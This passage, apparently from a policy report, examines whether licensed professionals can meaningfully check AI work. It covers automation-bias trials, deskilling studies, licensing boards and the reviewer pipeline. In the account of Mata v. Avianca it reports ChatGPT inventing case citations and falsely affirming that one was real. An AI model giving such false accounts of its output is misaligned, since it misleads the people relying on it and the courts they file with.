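| Board of Veterans' Appeals, 2024 | 29.7 | 37.5 | 42.7 |

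Lawyers do best in every row of the table. Compared with having no help, nonlawyers achieve 45 to 71 percent of the improvement that lawyers do. Part of each group's advantage may come from the cases it handles, because lawyers may pick stronger cases and clients may take simpler ones to nonlawyers.

Specialised experience seems to matter more than a law degree. A 1987 study of child abuse cases in Michigan found that trained volunteers and law students did better than court-appointed lawyers with no special training, and as well as lawyers who had it. Herbert Kritzer watched hearings in four kinds of proceeding in Wisconsin in the 1990s. Nonlawyers were effective in three of them, including disputes over unemployment pay. They struggled in tax appeals, where those who rarely appeared did not understand the rules of evidence.

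Engstrom and Knowlton regard a 2003 study of legal aid in England and Wales as the most rigorous. It compared solicitors with nonlawyer advisers at nonprofit agencies on welfare, debt, housing and employment problems, using records of 82,705 closed cases. Experienced solicitors also graded a set of files, and researchers posed as clients. The advisers got significantly better results, and the graders more often gave their files high marks. Clients also liked the time the advisers gave them, so the advantage may come as much from how the agencies were run as from who worked there.

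In a 2017 study of unemployment appeals in Washington, D.C., employers at first seemed to do better with lawyers than with nonlawyers. Workers with no representative won 47.6 percent of the time when the employer had a lawyer, and 67.5 percent when it had a nonlawyer, usually from a human resources firm. But the gap vanished in cases where the nonlawyer attended the hearing. The firms often sent nobody, to save money. They may have sent people only to cases they expected to win, which would make the nonlawyers who attended look more effective than they were. Even so, much of the difference in results came from the firms' decisions about when to send someone, as it did when Cigna set the pace for its doctors.

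Lawyers' own error rates are harder to find. In 2011, experts in England and Wales assessed 101 wills and found that a quarter failed to meet basic standards. Wills written by solicitors failed no less often than wills by others. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the result suggests that having a solicitor write a will does little to guarantee its quality.

Nonlawyers mostly do well in studies that compare them with lawyers, but Engstrom and Knowlton call these contests "rigged". At least one side has no lawyer in about three quarters of American civil cases, so they think the fair comparison is between a trained nonlawyer and no help at all. In every study they found that makes this comparison, the nonlawyer did better. The contests also tend to match specialised nonlawyers with specialised lawyers, whereas a law licence lets a patent lawyer take on a debt collection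 case even if they have never seen one.

Engstrom and Knowlton also object to judging legal providers on quality alone. The Mitsubishi Mirage, a small car, has 205 driver deaths per million registered vehicles, while the Mercedes-Benz E-Class has none. Yet the Mirage isn't banned, and it costs about a quarter as much. But car buyers can look up crash data, whereas Engstrom and Knowlton stress that little is known about the quality of lawyers' work. Their argument for choice would be stronger if clients could see a provider's record.

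No study has randomly assigned people to a lawyer or a nonlawyer. Nearly all the evidence comes from work that the law had already opened to nonlawyers, often because it was simple. The evidence is therefore much stronger for letting trained specialists handle debt cases or benefits claims than for letting them handle mergers.

### Nurse practitioners and doctors

Researchers can compare medical providers more easily, because most patients want the same thing and deaths are hard to hide, but the evidence still conflicts. Kleiner and three colleagues found no effect on mortality or malpractice lawsuits when states relaxed their limits on nurse practitioners. Johnson reads the wider research as showing that giving more independence to medical professionals other than doctors has increased the supply of care or lowered prices, with no detectable rise in adverse events.

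In *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), David Chan and Yiqun Chen studied 44 emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, where the staff on duty largely determined whether a patient saw a nurse practitioner or a doctor. Patients who saw a nurse practitioner stayed 11 percent longer and had 20 percent more preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days. Because patients could not easily choose who treated them, this is better evidence on the difference in skill than a comparison of state death rates, which depend on much besides routine care.

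Both findings can be true, because emergency medicine is harder than renewing a prescription, and because some patients in a state that loosens its rules would otherwise see nobody. The state comparisons include the benefit to those patients, while the emergency department study measures the effect on patients who would be treated either way. Both findings matter to a patient choosing between a nurse practitioner now and a doctor in three months.

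Chan and Chen also found that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner does better than a randomly chosen doctor 38 percent of the time. The figure would be 50 percent if the type of licence were unrelated to performance, and zero if every doctor outperformed every nurse practitioner. So the doctor's licence does predict better work here, on average, but it is a weak guide to how well any particular person performs. Utah could learn more about its reviewing physicians by testing each of them on cases with known errors than by checking that they hold a licence.

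### What happens to licence holders who do bad work

An entry exam cannot show whether an engineer is still careful at 55, so licensing has to rely on boards to discipline those who aren't. Rebecca Allensworth attended meetings of Tennessee's licensing boards for *The Licensing Racket* (2025). The alarm installers' board, which stopped the programmer with the face-recognition system, was about ten times as likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work as on one about poor service or safety. Allensworth, quoted in the podcast episode *Is Professional Licensing a Racket?*, calls licensing boards "a thicket of self-dealing and ineptitude" and argues that they keep bad workers in their jobs and good ones out.

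The board can prove that somebody lacks a licence by checking a register, but it may need an expert and a hearing to prove that somebody did poor work. The tenfold gap therefore need not mean that the board was protecting its friends, though the public is no better off under this explanation. The difficulty of proving poor work is also worrying for AI oversight, because a careless approval is at least as hard to prove as a careless installation. The alarm board is only one board in one state, and medical boards have more at stake, but Allensworth reports that they let doctors who had seriously harmed patients go on practising.

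Malpractice records also suggest that a licence doesn't guarantee good work. David Studdert and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2019) followed about 480,000 American doctors and the claims paid on their behalf between 2003 and 2015. About 2 percent of the doctors had two or more paid claims, and they accounted for 39 percent of all paid claims. More than 90 percent of the doctors with at least five went on practising. Some of them may have been good surgeons in risky specialties, since insurers also settle claims for reasons other than bad care, but it is hard to believe that nearly all were.

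In the reviewer model used earlier, the best review time rose from zero to seven minutes a file when the reviewer had a one in 1,000 chance of losing the licence over a missed error. With a one in 100,000 chance, it would be about six seconds. Nobody knows the true chance, but the lower figure is more plausible when boards seldom act on poor work.

Professionals may still fear their board more than the odds of discipline justify. They have spent years earning the licence, they hear about the rare colleague who lost one, and an investigation is unpleasant even when it ends without a penalty. The threat could make people somewhat more careful than the model implies. A state that relies on this fear to keep reviewers careful might want to find out whether they feel it.

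### Doing the work and checking it

Nearly all of this research measures people doing the work themselves. Checking work done by another person or an AI draws on much of the same knowledge but uses it differently. For example, someone drafting a will has to remember to say what happens if a beneficiary dies first, while a reviewer has to notice that this clause is missing from a document that otherwise reads well.

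Long training might matter more for checking work than for doing it, because a reviewer needs to know what ought to be there. Or it might matter less, since licensing exams mostly test whether candidates can reach the right answer, not whether they can find the mistake in a confidently worded wrong answer. Little in the research shows which is true. In the English legal aid study, solicitors graded other people's files, which is close to what a licensed reviewer of AI work does. But the researchers used those grades as their measure of quality, so they could not tell how many mistakes the graders had missed.

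## Whether licensed reviewers catch AI errors

The simplest way to measure how many mistakes a reviewer misses is to insert them before the review. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that did this with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's advice for half the physicians, while the other half's advice contained no errors.

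Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice hurt only the physicians who read it, it lowered their scores by about 20 points.

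The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Some of the gap may come from good advice raising the other group's scores. The physicians may also have been less careful because the patients were fictitious and no licence was at risk. But they had spent 20 hours learning about AI and knew they were in a study, so they had more warning than doctors get in ordinary practice.

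### Radiologists and mammograms

Radiologists have worked with AI for longer than most professionals, and a biopsy or later scan often shows whether a diagnosis was right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not, on average. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually better to give a case entirely to the AI or entirely to a radiologist.

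Another 2023 experiment found the opposite problem. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 percent right, the moderately experienced 25 percent and the most experienced 45 percent. The most experienced group was small, but the pattern suggests that long practice protects reviewers somewhat against AI errors.

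So reviewers can ignore good advice and accept bad advice. The form of the advice may explain part of the difference. Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities, while Dratsch's saw a definite category, which is easier to accept.

MASAI, a much larger Swedish trial with 105,934 women, has since tested AI in actual screening, with better results. Sánchez (2026) reviews its three published analyses in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish programme. For half the women, AI scored each mammogram for risk, so that most went to one radiologist and only the riskiest went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

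Radiologists in the AI-supported arm found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard arm, and did 44 percent fewer readings. Interval cancers, which turn up after a screening but before the next appointment, came to 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening found 80.5 percent of all cancers diagnosed in the period with AI, compared with 73.8 percent without. It correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both arms. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

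MASAI is the best evidence that professionals and AI can work well together, but it does not directly test whether radiologists catch the AI's errors. One radiologist still read the mammograms that the AI scored low, but the overall figures can't show how often that radiologist found a cancer the AI had missed. The gain may have come mostly from the AI finding things that people missed and assigning a second reader where one was useful.

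### Skill after routine use

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may also become worse at working without it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the first widely noticed evidence of this, from four Polish clinics that had started using AI to mark possible polyps on colonoscopy video. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI. In the three months before the clinics introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent.

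If AI caused the whole fall in detections, a few months of use cut these 19 experienced doctors' detections by about a fifth. But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random to use AI. Patients or workloads may have changed between the periods, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal for further research.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for the same deskilling in Norway and did not find it. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

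| Endoscopists | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The less experienced group did better while it had the AI. Its results were also better after the AI was removed than before, but that gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Those seen after the AI was removed were somewhat older, and more of them had symptoms. For the experienced group, neither change was distinguishable from chance.

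The Norwegian study is better designed for this question because it followed the same people through all three phases. But it also had no control group, and three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced group's figures are precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely. Their odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have been up to 24 percent lower after AI than before, while the odds in the Polish study fell by about 27 percent.

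The two studies used slightly different measures, though. The Polish one counted adenomas of any size, whereas the Norwegian one left out polyps under 5 millimetres. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI's gains came mainly from adenomas smaller than a centimetre. Doctors might therefore become somewhat worse at spotting the smallest growths without the Norwegian measure showing it. These growths are also the least dangerous.

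Both studies covered months of exposure in people who had learned the skill without AI, so they cannot show what happens to someone who trains with AI from the start. That is the most important case for engineers who may spend their first ten years approving calculations.

### Citations nobody looked up

Lawyers can check an AI's citations more easily than radiologists can check its reading of a scan, because looking up whether a case exists takes a minute or two. The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which lawyers cited several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague who was, Peter LoDuca, reviewed and signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up the cases. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered that it was. The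 judge found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through what he called "conscious avoidance".

Later court orders, several of them described in Vaquill (2026), show other gaps in checking. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers in Oregon deleted the invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. The judge called this a cover-up. In *Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a legal research tool from the company behind Westlaw. The court warned that errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted legal suppliers. Lawyers might reasonably trust such a product more than a general chatbot, but that trust may lead them to skip checking the cases it cites.

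Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the standard public list of such decisions. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them American. Vaquill's breakdown of the American entries attributes 885 to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. Lawyers accounted for 4 entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

Most penalties are modest. In the 158 lawyer entries with a recorded sum, the median is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204, in *Couvrette*. About one lawyer entry in five records a professional sanction. Courts have also tied the penalty to what the lawyer did after somebody noticed the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Rewarding candour gets errors corrected quickly, but it also means that a lawyer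 who doesn't check and then apologises promptly may lose very little.

These cases show that lawyers sometimes sign AI work without doing even the easiest check. They can't show how often, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. If American lawyers filed 100,000 documents with AI-supplied citations in roughly the first nine months of 2026, the 361 entries would amount to about one in 280, or about one in 2,800 if they filed a million. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists only decisions in which a court discussed the AI material and found or implied that a party had relied on it, with a few exceptions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

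The growth of the list is also hard to interpret. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported a rise from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, about three a day. Since then the list has grown by about five a day. Better detection could explain some of this, but eDiscovery Today doubts it, because better detection would also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a fair point, but a judge who did not suspect an invented citation in 2023 would have written no decision for anyone to find. Heavier use of AI probably explains much of the growth, and it would produce more failures even if lawyers checked as carefully as before.

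Some indirect evidence suggests that having a lawyer helps. People without lawyers account for 59 percent of the American entries but took part in only about 17 percent of federal civil cases in 2025, excluding those brought by prisoners. The comparison is rough because the list does not exclude prisoners, who seldom have a lawyer, and it includes state courts, where people without lawyers are far more common. People without lawyers may also use AI more than lawyers do. Still, lawyers' checking probably makes some difference, since it takes little effort to spot an invented case.

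Invented citations are also the easiest errors to detect. A list like Charlotin's would include few of the misread cases, and even fewer of the omissions that opponents have no reason to point out.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

A lawyer can catch an invented case without being better than the AI at law, but a doctor often can't tell that a diagnosis is wrong without working out the right one. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that suggests how hard checking a diagnosis could become. Its system, MAI-DxO, works through a case step by step, simulating a panel of clinicians who decide together what to ask and which tests to order (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

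According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's system reached the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

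An earlier version of the study (2025) barred physicians from using reference materials. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticised that and other artificial conditions in *AI vs doctors*. The new figures address part of the criticism, since reference materials closed less than a quarter of the gap. But the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a real patient with a baffling illness would normally see specialists.

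Suppose a physician with these scores had to approve the AI's diagnoses on the hard cases, and that the two made their mistakes independently. The AI would be right and the physician wrong in about 53 cases out of 100, and the physician would be right and the AI wrong in about 6. If they tended to get the same cases wrong, the ratio would favor the AI even more. A physician who overruled the AI at every disagreement would cut accuracy from 83 percent to 36 percent. The physician would do best to defer nearly always, which an outsider could not distinguish from nominal oversight. On the emergency cases, when only one of them was right, it would still be the AI about four and a half times as often.

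This arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because the physicians in the study never saw the AI's answers and so were not reviewing them. A reviewer who could not have thought of a rare disease may still notice, once the AI has named it, that the patient has never been to the region where it occurs. Reviewers can also send a doubtful case to a specialist instead of replacing the AI's answer with their own, and to do this they need only some ability to tell good answers from bad.

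The simulation may also overstate the AI's ability. A program answered the AI's questions and supplied its test results, so the AI did not have to deal with a patient who forgets a medicine or is embarrassed to mention one. The hard cases came from a journal that publishes them for their teaching value, so they included no healthy people whom the AI might wrongly diagnose as ill. The study did not measure whether any patient got better. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients would talk to the system and researchers would compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

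Evidence from real patients is consistent with the simulation. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports on another *Science* paper, in which OpenAI's o1, a model that is already two years old, identified the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67 percent of emergency cases at an early stage. The physicians in the study did worse. The researchers gave o1 information about patients whom others had treated, so this study also tested diagnosis rather than review.

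Physicians do not automatically benefit from an AI that is better than they are. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 50 physicians, half of whom could use GPT-4. According to Sánchez, physicians with the AI scored 76 percent, those without it scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Physicians would have scored higher by deferring to GPT-4 completely than by treating it as one opinion among several. The trial is old by the standards of AI, but the problem it found was how physicians used the model, and a stronger model might not fix that.

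If AI becomes even more accurate, a larger share of the reviewer's doubts would be false alarms. A hypothetical reviewer might notice half of the AI's wrong answers and wrongly doubt a tenth of its right ones. If the AI is wrong 17 times in 100, this reviewer raises about 17 doubts per 100 cases, and half of them are justified. If the AI is wrong once in 100, the reviewer raises about ten doubts, and only one in 21 is justified. A reviewer who learns that nearly all such doubts are unfounded will probably stop raising them.

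Regulators have sometimes avoided the problem by testing the AI system on its own and not requiring a reviewer. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes, in which an AI looked for eye damage with no specialist reading the images. It found 87.2 percent of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the others, which met targets agreed with the Food and Drug Administration in advance. The public then at least knows the error rate. This approach suits narrow yes-or-no questions much better than general consultations.

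### Conditions that help and hurt

The same reviewer misses a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2013 experiment, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe inserted mammograms showing cancer into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a batch where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. Someone reviewing a very reliable AI is always looking for rare errors. The review-time model used earlier ignored this effect, because it assumed that a reviewer catches the same share of errors in a given number of minutes however rare the errors are.

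High volume presumably makes reviewers worse at catching errors, but the trials here provide limited evidence on this because none of them varied how long reviewers had. In MASAI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and the programme found more cancers, which suggests that a reviewer's total load matters less than how the system distributes it. Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a claim, are an extreme case of high volume without such a system.

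Errors are probably harder to notice in fluent text than in a mark on an image. When a colonoscopy AI draws a box, the doctor can look at the spot, remove the growth and send it to a laboratory. In the randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, using the AI raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. A well-written paragraph of clinical reasoning gives the reader no particular spot to check. It also contains reasons for its conclusion, and the physicians in the trial with planted errors seem to have found the wrong reasons convincing.

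Checkable sources help in the same way as the box, if somebody checks them. A citation lets a lawyer test a claim in a minute, but it does not reveal a case that the AI should have cited, just as a box does not help a doctor find a polyp that the software missed. Tools that show their sources may therefore make reviewers good at catching invented material, though still bad at catching omissions.

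The most natural remedy for automation bias is for reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Sánchez recommends that clinicians do this and then treat the answer as one more piece of evidence, but presents it as a proposal that nobody has properly tested. It seems likely to help reviewers catch planted errors. It would help less if the AI were much better than the reviewer, because the reviewer would usually be wrong when the two disagreed. It also takes nearly as long as doing the work without AI, so a hospital or law firm might do it for a sample of cases but probably wouldn't pay for it on every one.

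Of the conditions that help reviewers catch errors, licensing rules may neglect feedback most. Staff in a screening programme learn of missed cancers within a couple of years, and a pathologist soon tells an endoscopist whether a polyp mattered. Lawyers get feedback from their opponents, at least on citations, but a lawyer who drafts a will seldom gets any. Even doctors who see the outcome of each case may miss a fault that shows only across many patients. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who had sepsis and one who did not, the model rated the first as higher risk only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Clinicians had not noticed the problem in routine use.

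Airport security partly solves the problems of rare errors and missing feedback. Its scanners add pictures of weapons to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, which keeps screeners looking and lets managers measure what they miss. A licensing board could similarly require that known errors be mixed into a reviewer's files and removed before they do harm. Utah's physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's refill recommendations at first review, but they were looking at real requests, so nobody knows how many errors there were to find.

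## How each outcome would change oversight of AI work

A licensing board can plant errors in a reviewer's files only if there is still a reviewer. Delay keeps a professional at work on every case, and nominal oversight keeps the professional's signature. Erosion leaves the checking to the company that built the AI, the client who uses it, and the insurers and courts that deal with the damage. The three outcomes do roughly this well on the four tests of oversight:

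| Test | Delay | Nominal oversight | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Good, but slow and expensive | Poor, except for obvious errors | Good for common faults, poor for unusual cases |
| Rejection | Strong | Lawful, but risky for an employee | Clients may ignore the advice but often cannot judge it |
| Accountability | Licence and liability | The same in law, weak in practice | Liability only, if the victim can sue |
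| Independence | Some interest in finding fault with the AI | Weak if the AI's seller employs the reviewer | Weak for developers, stronger for insurers and courts |

If licensing delays substitution, professionals would be good at catching AI errors because they would have done enough of the work to understand it. They would also earn more if the software looked unreliable, so some of their corrections may be unnecessary, but this bias is fairly safe.

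Delay harms people who never reach a professional. Engstrom and Engstrom (2025), two Stanford law professors writing to Montana's supreme court, cite estimates that Americans have more than 150 million new civil legal problems a year and that at least 120 million go unresolved. Low-income Americans get no help, or too little, with 92 percent of the problems that affect them substantially. In medicine, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription, including being unable to afford it. The four tests leave out all these people because they apply only to work that somebody does.

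Nominal oversight might reach more people, since a lawyer who charged $25 for a five-minute look at an AI-drafted answer to a debt claim could serve clients who will never pay $600. But if the limited supply of licences kept the price up, clients would pay the price of careful review and get only a signature. Nominal oversight does the most harm to people who relax when they see the seal but would otherwise have had careful work or checked the document more closely themselves. The reviewer can lawfully refuse to sign, but an employer that expects thirty approvals an hour will notice who refuses.

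If licensing erodes, more of the oversight would fall to developers, clients, insurers and courts. A developer can find faults that no single professional would see, such as a clause used in thousands of wills that fails in one state. But it learns only of the errors reported to it, and it earns money by releasing the product. Clients know their own circumstances but often not the law or the medicine. An insurer loses money on every successful claim, so it has a reason to demand testing before it covers an AI. Insurer oversight works better for prescriptions than for wills, where claims may take decades to arrive. Courts see only a small share of the mistakes, and only after the harm has occurred.

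People who now get no help would gain the most from the erosion of licensing. *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations* (Butler, 2026) quotes the director of Utah's court self-help centre on the state's sandbox for legal services, where the test is whether a service is better than "the absolute nothing" people have now. That is a sensible standard for debt defendants, more than 90 percent of whom lose by default in some places. It is too low for people who would otherwise have paid a lawyer, and the same software will serve both groups. Bad help can also be worse than none, as when a patient with epilepsy gets bad advice about stopping a drug.

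### A filing, a refill and a bridge

The best way to supervise AI work depends on the task. In a lawsuit, the opposing side independently checks each court filing at its own expense, but it will not point out what the filing left out. A lawyer with ten minutes to review an AI-drafted brief would therefore probably do better to look for what is missing than to polish what is there. Slowing AI substitution in litigation mostly protects clients who can already pay for a lawyer, while people who represent themselves are using AI anyway.

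Prescription renewals are numerous and similar, so a state can measure how often the AI gets them wrong. Most errors do modest harm, and a pharmacist sees each order before the patient takes anything. Checking a good sample of renewals could well protect patients better than having a tired physician approve every request. But an error rate would not measure missed check-ups. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for check-ups on other things. An AI could renew a blood-pressure drug correctly for five years while nobody examined the patient. Requiring an occasional visit would fix this, though it would be less convenient.

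Each bridge design is a one-off, so reviewers cannot judge it by sampling. The people who drive over the bridge did not choose the engineer, and a mistake may stay hidden until the bridge carries a load. A careful independent check costing $100,000 adds only 1 percent to the cost of a $10 million bridge. Britain requires a separate organisation to check its most complex road structures.

Independent checks can fail too. In 2018 a pedestrian bridge at Florida International University collapsed during construction and killed six people. The design firm had hired another firm to check the design, but that firm analysed only the finished bridge, not the stages of construction. Federal investigators found that the inadequate review contributed to the collapse. An AI could cheaply analyse every stage, and a checker who used different software from the designer's would be less likely to make the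 same mistakes. Slower AI substitution harms the public least in engineering, because few towns lack a bridge just because they can't afford the engineer's fee.

### Where future reviewers will come from

Any arrangement that keeps a human reviewer depends on people who can recognise a beam that is barely strong enough or a bad contract. Most professionals learned this through simple work that AI can now do. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Axios that junior legal work has always served two purposes, billing and training (*AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, 2026). *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that cash machines and office software replaced some tasks but left people other ways into the occupation, whereas AI often replaces the tasks on which beginners learn.

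The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more, and it is concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the task itself rather than assist a person.

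Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. In a related estimate comparing the most and least exposed fifths, the shortfall drops from 18 percentage points to 9 after they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. The gap was also only about 2 points in a national survey up to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The trend may partly reflect something else that has hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

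The study does not separate licensed from unlicensed work, so it cannot show whether a licence protects beginners. It also provides little evidence about doctors and lawyers, because few people qualify as either by the age of 25. Young accountants, engineers, nurses and teachers are in the data, but the main results combine them with everyone else.

Hiring figures for new lawyers do not show a collapse. NALP's *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists* (2026) reports that 84.6 percent of 2025 law graduates found jobs that require a law licence, the highest share since the association adopted its current categories in 2001. Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired about 540 fewer graduates than the year before. That 7.5 percent drop was the first since 2014, according to Above the Law, but the graduating class was also smaller. Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026) reports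 that the 200 largest American firms made 7,489 entry-level hires in 2022 and 7,426 in 2025, although the firms grew a great deal over that period.

Firms may be starting to rely on each other for training. Global Legal Post's *Demand for AI experience drives lateral associate hiring increase, study finds* describes a Citi survey in which 86 percent of large firms planned to have more associates by the end of 2027, but only 35 percent planned to take on more first-years. A firm can save money by hiring associates whom a rival has trained, but only if other firms keep training them.

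A simple calculation suggests that the number of recruits matters less than what they learn. Suppose people in a profession work for 35 years and need ten years' experience to review well, and hiring falls permanently by one fifth. The number of experienced reviewers stays the same for ten years and is only 8 percent lower after twenty. If instead hiring holds up but recruits spend their first ten years approving AI output, then after twenty years 40 percent of the reviewers with ten years' experience have never done the work themselves. AI may need much less checking by then, or may do work that people cannot check at all, but a state that plans to rely on human reviewers cannot count on either.

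Employers will probably automate the training tasks first. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed extra capacity, half of them for standardised tasks and half for complex tasks that require judgment. Managers given the complex tasks were less willing to use AI instead of a junior employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, but rated human oversight only 0.15 points more important. The scenario was hypothetical, but most of the managers used AI at least several times a week.

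*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests rebuilding entry-level jobs around correcting AI. In a call centre, someone might start by handling the calls that the AI passes on, then evaluate the AI's work, and later design its conversations. The paper does not establish whether firms would pay for this. Juniors would learn little from correcting AI unless somebody told them what they had missed, so planted errors could be as useful for training as for testing.

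Licensing rules could help train reviewers, because some already require supervised practice. Engineers generally need about four years of experience for a full licence, and doctors train for years in hospitals, but most American lawyers can practise alone as soon as they pass the bar exam. An engineering board could require candidates to do part of their four years without AI, so every firm would have to bear some of the training cost. This would make entering the profession more expensive, so a board should be able to show that the requirement produces better reviewers.

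### Making review count

Reformers have proposed many other ways to improve oversight. Some want to make a professional's approval mean more, and others assume professionals will stop approving each case.

| Proposal | Outcome it assumes | Tests it would improve |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review duties and caseload limits | Nominal oversight, unless the law prevents it | Detection, and rejection if caseloads fall |
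| Sampling with published error rates | Erosion of case-by-case approval | Detection, and independence if outsiders choose the sample |
| Credentials for AI workflows | Delay, with professionals controlling the AI | Detection |
| Credentials that carry strict liability | Nominal oversight | Accountability |
| Licences for firms | Erosion of the individual licence | Accountability |
| Licences for AI systems | Erosion | Detection before release, and accountability |
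| Strict liability for developers | Erosion | Accountability |

Utah's AI office and a state legislator have drafted a minimum review duty for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reached the patient. The draft lists five things that would not count, and it defines two kinds of AI that could act without such a review. One would take clinical actions under an approved written protocol before a provider looked at them, and the other would diagnose, treat or prescribe on its own. The company would be held responsible as a health-care provider and could not avoid malpractice claims. The draft would therefore let some AI work without a reviewer, while trying to stop companies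 from counting a cursory look as review.

*Governing AI in Mental Health* describes bills in Oklahoma, Texas, Rhode Island and Massachusetts that would require real-time supervision or continuous monitoring of AI mental health services. Duties tied to one kind of licence can leave gaps. *Governing AI for Mental Health* notes that Illinois's therapy law does not cover physicians, so a psychologist faces penalties for some uses of AI, while a psychiatrist treating the same patient does not.

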